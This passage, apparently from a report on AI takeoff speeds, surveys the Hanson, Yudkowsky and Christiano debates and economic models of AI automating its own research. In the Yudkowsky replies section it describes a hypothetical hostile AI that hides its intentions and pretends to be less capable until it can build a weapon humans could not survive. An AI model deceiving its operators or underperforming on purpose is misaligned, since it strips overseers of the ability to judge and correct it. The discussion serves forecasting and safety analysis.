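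Hanson objected to the idea that his comparisons with farming and industry were superficial. He argued that an abstraction ignores some details to emphasise others, and that its usefulness depends on the question. If a hammer and a mask had similar colours and textures, that would matter to someone decorating a wall, but not to someone deciding which was easier to carry. For machine intelligence, he preferred the well-tested abstractions of growth economics to Yudkowsky's own.

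Yudkowsky replied that people need causal reasoning to choose an abstraction. Hanson had listed volume and mass as what matters when putting a hammer in a toolkit, but anyone who pictures packing the toolkit will see that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has very little volume and would still be a nuisance. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" nearly assumed the conclusion. He thought the origin of life showed the danger, because an observer who had watched only stars and planets for nine billion years would have had no similar event from which to predict a squirrel.

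Hanson answered that growth economists had long studied systems like the one in Yudkowsky's scenario, which was largely self-contained, had a capacity that depended on its knowledge, and grew faster because of feedback. He also saw a quarter to a half chance that the historical pattern would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky is right that a record of human innovation may be a poor guide once machines do the innovating. But Hanson also expected machines to speed up progress. Faster minds alone do not give any one project an advantage, because its competitors may have them too. To predict a single winner, Yudkowsky also needed to show that the gains would stay within one project, and his argument about causes supports that much less than it supports faster progress. People can at least observe Hanson's factors, such as how much competing AI projects copy from one another.

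### Hanson's later statements

Hanson wrote *Foom Update* in May 2022, when people were urging him to change his mind because of large AI models. He wrote that these systems used fairly simple designs, enormous amounts of data and "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". The best were also not much better than the second and third best. He considered this only weak evidence about more advanced AI, but did not think it made foom more likely. His remark about self-improvement described the systems of 2022 and may not apply to later ones.

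In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argued that a local explosion would require three rare things at once. The advance would have to come in one very large lump, improve abilities broadly, and stay secret inside one project for a long time. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a commenter on the essay observed that the first two are probably correlated, because an AI that could improve itself might well make rapid progress. If broad self-improvement raised the chance of a large jump to one half, the combined chance would be one in two hundred.

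Hanson still expected explosive growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes a 2023 summary of his position, in which he expected a transition sometime in the next few centuries. It would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster". In an interview that year for Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he predicted that artificial life would eventually conquer the Earth, and that its values were unlikely to be very similar to ours.

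Hanson has expected human-level software to take centuries. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he reasoned that if progress comes in many small pieces and nobody knows how many remain, there is little reason to think that human-level AI is only five years away. In a 2024 debate he said it was "not at all crazy" to think that people would still do some jobs better than machines in 2100. Moll and Imas, who expect much less growth than he does, wrote in September 2026 that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening. If so, Hanson's estimate of centuries was probably wrong, though he measures AI progress mainly by how many jobs machines can do more cheaply than people. A long wait for AI also wouldn't tell us whether one project would then pull ahead.

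By the autumn of 2026, Hanson was writing mostly about cultural drift, his term for changes in a society's values that go uncorrected even when they are harmful. One of his few posts about AI was *Don't Other AIs*, published on 25 September 2026. Its title echoes a complaint in the 2023 essay, where he attributed some of the fear of AI to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind.

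## Christiano's case for fast but continuous change

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains. Machine learning then advanced much faster than brain emulation, which made his version of gradualism less relevant. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the next leading gradualist. Christiano's view is closer to Yudkowsky's than Hanson's was, since he expects AI to improve AI and growth to accelerate beyond anything in history. But he thinks weaker AI will have transformed the world before then, because people will have had good reasons to build it.

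### The four-year doubling

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Output doubles in eight years if it grows by about 9 per cent a year, in four years at 19 per cent, and in two years at 41 per cent. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the essay in 2021, he put current growth at 3 to 4 per cent.

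The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any economy that doubled in a year would pass the test, because any four years that included that year would also show a doubling. This makes the test harder to pass than it sounds. If output grows by 3, 3, 10 and 30 per cent in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth, it has grown by only about 52 per cent in the first four. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though people had two years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

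Christiano wrote that the main disagreement was about what would happen before superintelligent AI, not after it. He expected AI to bring growth of perhaps 50 per cent a year before it brought 100 per cent, with a gap of years rather than months or decades. People would then be working on AI safety in a world where "everything is already going crazy". He thought others were planning for a world that looked much like 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage. He did not find his own picture especially reassuring, because governments would have only a few years to respond and could easily fail.

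Yudkowsky thought it was disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. The impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the impact may well come at a later date. On the graph he would have drawn, the slow curve starts rising shortly before the fast one peaks, and reaches the same height afterwards. Christiano's definition can't settle this, because it gives only the order of two events, not their dates.

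### A slightly weaker system first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would also transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so the transformation will already be under way when the better system arrives.

Christiano supported this with an argument about investment. Suppose a company can raise $100 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could presumably have raised $50 billion to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. Similarly, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage, then used it to take the company's assets.

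In 2021 he described two regularities behind this, though he did not present them as laws. Making a technology valuable usually takes a great deal of work, and more people work on a technology when the rewards are larger. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussions, added that when thousands of people contribute to a field, their many small advances tend to average out. A single huge leap in algorithms would be unusual at any time, he argued, and a fast takeoff of Yudkowsky's kind seemed to need one to happen just as AI was starting to speed up its own development.

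### Possible exceptions

Much of the essay is about why the slightly weaker system might be far less useful than the argument assumes. One possible reason is that it lacks a crucial ingredient. Christiano thought there were few historical examples of this, and that AI in particular had depended relatively little on single insights. Yudkowsky's examples included the first nuclear weapons, DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano did not think the transformer was such a large jump. He guessed that an older design, with routine fixes, was only about three times behind it at modelling language. He agreed that one missing trick often holds back an individual project, but thought this was much rarer for the leading projects, which have already made the easy improvements.

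There might also be a threshold of generality, below which an AI is a limited tool and above which it can learn almost anything. Christiano replied that if generality is so useful, developers will give up speed or spend more money to get it early, so the first general systems should be weak. He made a similar point about human evolution, which had not been selecting for the ability to invent things. Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that the first general systems would be weak, but did not think this was enough to establish a slow takeoff. The developers of a weak general system could give it a hundred times as much computing power, and it might start with abilities that early humans never had, such as writing computer code. A slow takeoff would require the system to be useful enough to double the world economy and yet take years to become much more powerful. This is a serious gap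 in the essay, because Christiano argues that weaker systems will come first without showing how much earlier.

Another possible exception is an approach that almost everyone has neglected. Christiano expected people to see powerful AI coming and invest heavily in every promising route, leaving few large improvements for an outsider to find. He and Yudkowsky argued about this mostly through the board game Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year. By DeepMind's figures, a later version of AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress at the old rate. After various corrections, Christiano thought DeepMind had been about ten years ahead of schedule, which he admitted was much more than his first estimate of five. He attributed this to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers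 had set the pace. But he expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI could transform the world. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total investment in AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky answered that even in a crowded field, few people may be working on the approach that matters. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, the world was spending a great deal on transport but very little on machines like theirs. Similarly, AI companies might spend a trillion dollars while a small project elsewhere produced the crucial prototype. He thought Christiano was imagining a world without secrets, where everyone knows which research will succeed and funds it as soon as possible.

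Self-improvement was the exception that mattered most to Yudkowsky. Christiano wrote that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied with his old comparison to a nuclear reactor, which behaves completely differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 new ones instead of 0.999. He argued that a small improvement could take an AI across a similar threshold.

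Christiano did not think there was such a threshold. Human researchers already use their results to get further results, so the feedback exists before AI contributes. If people make one unit of progress a year, while AI adds an eighth of a unit in the first year and doubles its contribution every year, total progress in successive years is 1.125, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 units. AI matches people in the fourth year and overtakes them in the fifth, and progress speeds up considerably without a jump.

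Continuous change could still speed up very quickly. In the fastest case Christiano found plausible, AI's output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, then doubles in six months, then three, and so on. He thought it more likely that people and AI would work faster together than AI could alone, which would make the change begin earlier and look less abrupt. But he also thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research for a long time and then changed their minds.

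### Yudkowsky's replies

MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, summarised the two positions in its index to the 2021 conversations. Christiano thought developers essentially had the technology for general AI already, in systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and would steadily scale it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build general AI, and that the discovery would probably surprise people.

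Yudkowsky accepted that progress would look smooth on some measure. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. But earlier nuclear systems had produced very little power, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent more slowly. He saw the same pattern in business, where nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thought Christiano kept assuming that 95 per cent of the technology would have at least 10 per cent of the effect.

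AI might also have thresholds. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of its intentions from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide all of them, and then to act. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a hostile AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that humans could not survive, it should pretend to be less capable for a year, so people would see unusually slow progress and then a catastrophe.

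Christiano responded by looking at what people were trying to improve. Few people worked on flight before the Wright brothers, and aeroplanes needed decades of further work before they mattered much to travel. He considered the atomic bomb the most extreme case, but even that took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, and the United States, which built it, accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions. He thought AI had already had its equivalent of the first flight and was now in the long period of improvement.

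AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives Christiano some support, since it finds that large jumps in existing technological trends appear to be rare. But it separates out cases where a measure first rises above zero, which must happen once for every measure that starts there. Powered flight and nuclear explosions are arguably examples. The rarity of jumps is therefore good evidence for Christiano's view if powerful AI will be a better version of existing AI, but much weaker evidence if it will do something that earlier systems could not do at all. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the related objection that whether a far better algorithm exists is a fact about computer science, and the history of ships and bridges is little evidence about it.

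Yudkowsky also doubted that weak AI could change the economy much. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that cutting this to an hour would not help because regulation and manufacturing took up the rest of the time. Laws that restricted house-building would also restrict AIs that built houses. A car that could drive itself in 99 per cent of situations was worth almost nothing without roads set aside for it. He thought a company might have the technology for a truly self-driving car and still destroy the world before regulators approved the car.

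Christiano replied that he expected explosive growth to begin outside housing and healthcare, in factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and computer chips. He thought it unlikely that every country would forbid all of these. He expected computing and AI to make up 10 to 20 per cent of world output by the time AI took over AI research. Yudkowsky conceded part of this. If chip production were 2.5 per cent of the economy and quadrupled, output would rise by less than a tenth, but he said this would look to him like part of a foom.

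Yudkowsky forecast that growth would stay at around 5 per cent a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no year of 30 or 3,000 per cent growth in between. He thought world output tends to stay on its trend because it is the sum of so many things, until an AI can build its own technology without going through the human economy. Kokotajlo has also called world output an overrated measure of takeoff. This reply leaves the main argument partly intact, because slightly weaker AIs could exist, and could even be speeding up AI research, without any effect appearing in economic statistics. But it counts against using a four-year doubling of output as the test.

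### Cotra's question and the probabilities

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, joined the conversation on 21 September 2021 and helped work out what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about. She noticed that Yudkowsky did not insist on a takeoff of a few hours. He had said that AI might take a couple of years to go from below human level to far above it, which was roughly what Christiano expected. She asked how they would spread their probability between two hours and two years. Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely, while Yudkowsky, as she understood him, thought almost anything in that range was possible.

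Christiano explained his answer with a hypothetical graph showing how long each AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. He guessed that this time might halve every year. If so, the first AI that could do it in two years would appear about thirteen years before the first that could do it in two hours, and would finish long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but didn't think it was clear that it would come more than two years earlier. If it came only one year earlier, the faster AI would reach superintelligence first.

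Cotra then suggested that the graph should start at infinity, because an AI such as GPT-3 would never reach superintelligence by itself, however long it ran. As Cotra understood them, Yudkowsky expected the time to drop at some point from infinity straight to a small number, whereas Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then fall gradually. Christiano said this was probably the most important disagreement. Neither had much evidence about it, since nobody had built an AI that could reach superintelligence by itself.

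Christiano was less certain than his role in the debate might suggest. He put the probability of a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it at about 30 per cent. He had chosen that threshold so that a fast takeoff would break with any plausible historical precedent. He gave 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagined, about the same as he gave to several other strange outcomes, including no explosive growth at all. Rohin Shah of DeepMind started from 5 per cent, supposing for the sake of argument that one technology in twenty makes a sudden jump in its effects, and he saw nothing about AI that should move him far from that figure.

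Yudkowsky did not give a comparable number, but called it "massively overdetermined" that there would be no four-year doubling first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. Christiano therefore gave a fast takeoff, as he defined it, nearly a one-in-three chance, while Yudkowsky thought it almost certain.

### Why they struggled to find a bet

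Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people who reasoned like Christiano. Christiano rejected this and offered to bet on almost anything, including the revenue of AI products, wages, test scores and the price of computing. He argued that if his way of thinking had a poor record, Yudkowsky should be able to win a bet against him on at least one topic.

But Yudkowsky also expected most existing trends to continue for a few more years. He thought something would break upwards but didn't know what, and said he could not have picked out Go in 2015. Cotra suggested a bet on a basket of tests, which Yudkowsky would win if scores on enough of them rose faster than their trends predicted. He liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break. He did predict that AI would pass through the range of human ability more and more quickly, as it had with Go compared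 with chess. But he suspected that Christiano would find the same pattern in past figures and extrapolate it too.

Their expectations for Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, show the difficulty. Christiano thought its revenue might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. A smooth rise would therefore have supported Christiano's view without counting much against Yudkowsky's, which allowed for nearly any outcome.

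Even a clear result did little to settle the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. In late 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from very little experience, seemingly about a quarter of what the earlier program they compared it with had needed. Yudkowsky at first thought this might refute Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano replied that the field had probably improved by similar factors in previous years, that few people worked on this problem, and that he would have given such a jump more than a 10 per cent chance. He said he would be much more surprised if the technique became crucial to robotics, where far larger teams were competing. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he pointed to an event, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano was talking about.

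The timing of the evidence also made it hard to bet. A year of 10 per cent growth caused by AI would have counted for Christiano, and Yudkowsky said he would acknowledge it. But the event that would vindicate Yudkowsky was the end of the world, when it would be too late to settle a bet. Christiano thought that a theory with no distinctive predictions about the period before then should not claim credit for past predictions. This is a fair point about track records, though it does not make the theory false. They eventually bet on how soon AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

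## Models of AI improving AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to speed up AI research, but neither could say by how much. Later researchers tried to estimate the speedup with equations from the economics of innovation. The equations allow for two opposing effects: better AI does more research, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Mathematical models had included the first effect for decades. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, argued, as Yudkowsky later did, that once AI took over the research behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed would take half as long as the last. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this argument ignores the growing amount of labour that Moore's law has required.

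### The research equation

Most of the newer models start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In the version for AI, A is software efficiency, meaning the amount of useful work that a fixed stock of computers can do, and L is research labour:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, unless more researchers join.

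While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's k. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of research yields more than enough extra AI researchers for the next doubling, and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows one case of each, with a first doubling that takes six months.

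| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| Time to improve about a thousandfold | 2.9 years | 10 years |
| Time to improve about a millionfold | 3.6 years | 50 years |

In the first case, all the doublings together take just under four years, however many there are. In the second, software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. The difference would be hard to see at first, because the second doubling takes 5.2 months in the first case and 6.9 months in the second case.

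The value of r shows whether progress accelerates, but not by how much. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the one before, and the whole series would take seven and a half years.

No real process would reach the infinity at the end of the first column. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a program running at half its maximum efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient. Ord adds that even a perfect neural network might be far from the best possible use of a computer, and that training data may lack information about many subjects. The equation stops being a good description near such limits, but it could still be useful before then, since a thousandfold improvement in three years would be extraordinary even if progress then stopped.

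### When research also needs compute

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

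Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labour L and experiment compute E matter equally, and that both start at 1. Total research input is then

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If labour grows a hundredfold and compute stays the same, research input grows about thirtyfold when σ is 2 and tenfold when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, research input not quite doubles, and adding more labour would never take it past double.

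If the number of chips is fixed, the loop eventually stalls when σ is below 1, however favourable the other numbers are. When σ is 1, the returns to labour in this example halve, so r falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and progress slows instead of exploding. When σ is above 1, labour can eventually make up for the missing compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model implied almost no substitution, while the other implied fairly easy substitution. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. If they do, a chip that could once run a hundred useful experiments may later run only one.

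Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think developers could probably work around the shortage of computing power. Better algorithms have reduced how much of it experiments and training runs need, so the same chips could run more of them. This is a good reply if small experiments remain informative, but a weaker one if improvements only help very large models.

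There is some evidence for the second possibility. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been much faster at large scales than at small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the developer gets more compute. They also suggest that Gundlach's finding could arise because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would work well with it. Developers might have found different methods if they had expected their compute to stay the same.

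### Estimates of the returns to research

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy covered both software and hardware, and allowed AI to take over research gradually. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, Davidson divided research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20 per cent of them to doing all of them. Each task AI took over sped up research, which brought the next task within reach sooner. With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for human-level AI. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

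In March 2025, Eth and Davidson asked a narrower question: if AI fully automated AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed, would progress keep accelerating after the initial jump? That jump would come from companies running far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

To answer this question, Eth and Davidson needed r, which can be estimated from past growth rates. If software has been improving steadily, the effect of adding researchers must have cancelled out the effect of new ideas becoming harder to find. This means λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input. Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of computing and concluded that r was probably above 1. In that case, the first fully automated AI researchers might produce dramatically better AI within months.

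The method measures research input by the number of researchers. Those researchers also got more compute every year, so some of the progress attributed to them may have been impossible on a fixed number of chips.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated the explosion's size in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

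Other estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated it at below 1 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill got higher figures for language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), but warned that the data were weak and that the standard model was probably wrong in important ways. Tadepalli collected these estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and added another, based mainly on how quickly the cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen.

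| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 | several areas of computing |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | mainly the cost of running AI |

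Tadepalli also objects to the equation itself, because it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

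An explosion needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers, running on the same computers, has to cover more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, partly because the data are so noisy. The model also leaves out the need for compute for experiments and training, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

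### Research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, divides AI progress into three stages in its December 2025 model. The first ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI develops "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence.

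Taste matters because it could partly overcome a shortage of compute. An AI that chooses experiments twice as well learns more from the same chips, whereas one that only writes code faster soon has to wait for chips to run its experiments. In the fastest simulations, better taste leads to still better taste quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and superintelligence arrives within months of full research automation. In others, progress stops accelerating, and superintelligence arrives only once more compute is available.

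Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his own estimates into the model. It gave a 26 per cent chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 43 per cent in under three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the inputs are intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines. Thomas Kwa of METR later made a simpler version with eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, this version predicts 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032.

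A 2026 revision of the group's model accounts for the time it takes to train a new AI system. In the revised model, a better algorithm no longer speeds up research as soon as the AI finds it, because developers first have to train a system that uses it. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In the same revision, the group moved its forecasts for the start of takeoff slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gave a 25 per cent chance that delays missing from the model would make takeoff last at least six months.

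### Is the loop strong enough?

In July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists published a model in which AI progress can accelerate without full automation. It multiplies the strengths of three links: from research to better software, from better software to more capable AI, and from more capable AI to more research. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when companies add no more people or chips.

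They assumed that software efficiency and research input had both been tripling every year, which gives a value of 1 for the first link. For the second, they used the relationship between compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. Those 4.5 points would have to double research input to keep the acceleration going, or increase it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

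The third link is the least certain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so doubling software efficiency would raise research input by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

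Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because it relies on staff judging their own productivity and counts only work that people do. But it is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest points may have added much more than the first ones. In a shorter note for METR, also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

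An acceleration might also be temporary or narrow. If AI could improve only some parts of training, the loop would eventually stall at the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. AI might also become much better at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at the messier tasks that matter to the rest of the economy. But better AI also brings in money for chips and data, which could strengthen the loop.

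In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used the economists' model and reached a more sceptical conclusion. He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of other technologies, but thinks that even keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing down.

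With a fourfold productivity gain, the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two. Naam's figure of five to ten implies that AI contributes much less. If the other two links are unchanged, those 16 ECI points would have raised research input by only about 30 to 60 per cent. That is plausible if staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, or if faster coding does little for research as a whole.

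GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* came out the next day, 28 September 2026. Alan Chan and a large group of co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands. They thought preliminary evidence suggested that this could overcome diminishing returns and the delays caused by tasks that are hard to automate. Naam's estimate is based on AI's contributions while working alongside people, and nobody has yet tested how well such figures apply when AI does all the research.

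### The time each cycle takes

The research equation treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice, an AI has to design a successor, which must be trained and tested before it can do research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that it determines whether growth can head towards infinity at a particular date.

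If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity after one year. If the AI instead improves in yearly steps, adding A² each time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date because it has grown by a finite number of steps, each of finite size.

A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the system completes infinitely many cycles before then, so the cycles must shrink quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Halving the length each time is quick enough, but cycles of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, are not, because their total length grows without limit. When the cycles do shrink quickly enough, A can reach infinity even if each cycle adds only a fixed amount.

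Ord thinks that generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months to develop, and new chip-making technology can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced slow human work, settle into a very fast exponential, and then level off. His argument rules out infinite progress, which few people expected, but still allows an intelligence explosion. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

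Short cycles matter more for Yudkowsky's original forecast of a takeoff within weeks or hours. If training a successor takes three months, an AI cannot go through dozens of generations in a week, however good its ideas are. To take off that fast, it would need a single enormous improvement or a way to improve without retraining.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number". Like Yudkowsky's k, it must exceed 1 for gains to grow from one cycle to the next. The number is higher when each gain in AI's research ability adds more to later research, and lower when the next gain becomes harder to achieve. Spending more can speed up progress without changing this number. If the number is 1.5 and the cycle takes six months, extra spending cannot make gains grow faster than about 1.5-fold every six months unless it also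 shortens the cycle.

Burtsev's model also bears on whether a takeoff would be local. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither can sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen across an industry before any single company was capable of one, much as Hanson expected growth to depend on a whole economy. If every company were above 1 from its own work, they wouldn't need to share improvements to sustain an acceleration.

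### Where the inputs differ

Much of the disagreement is over how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of developing a model. If research input has grown about 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli assumes, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.5 and the highest about 2.7. The estimates measure different things, so averaging them would not help much. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of software improvement accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens.

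Research input is also hard to measure. Tadepalli counts staff, while Cunningham and colleagues want to include the compute that companies use for experiments and for running AI researchers. Companies do not publish enough about their spending to allow this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If software progress did not speed up to match, r may be lower now than older data suggest.

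The models also differ in how they represent the contribution of a better AI. In the basic equation, greater efficiency provides more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since a company could use some of its research to make the AI more intelligent instead. The AI Futures Project tries to account for gains in intelligence through research taste, but has to guess how quickly taste improves. Adding experiments and training time to a model slows the takeoff it predicts, and models without them probably overestimate the speed.

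Most of the software-only calculations assume a fixed number of chips, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. This growth can matter more than whether r is above 1. In the first table's slowing case, where r is 0.75, progress no longer slows if the compute that runs AI researchers grows 3.3-fold every year, and growth in software efficiency settles at about 36-fold a year. Shortages of experiment compute would reduce that figure, perhaps greatly, but a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still produce very rapid progress as long as companies kept adding chips.

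## Insights, or content and compute: what has driven AI progress

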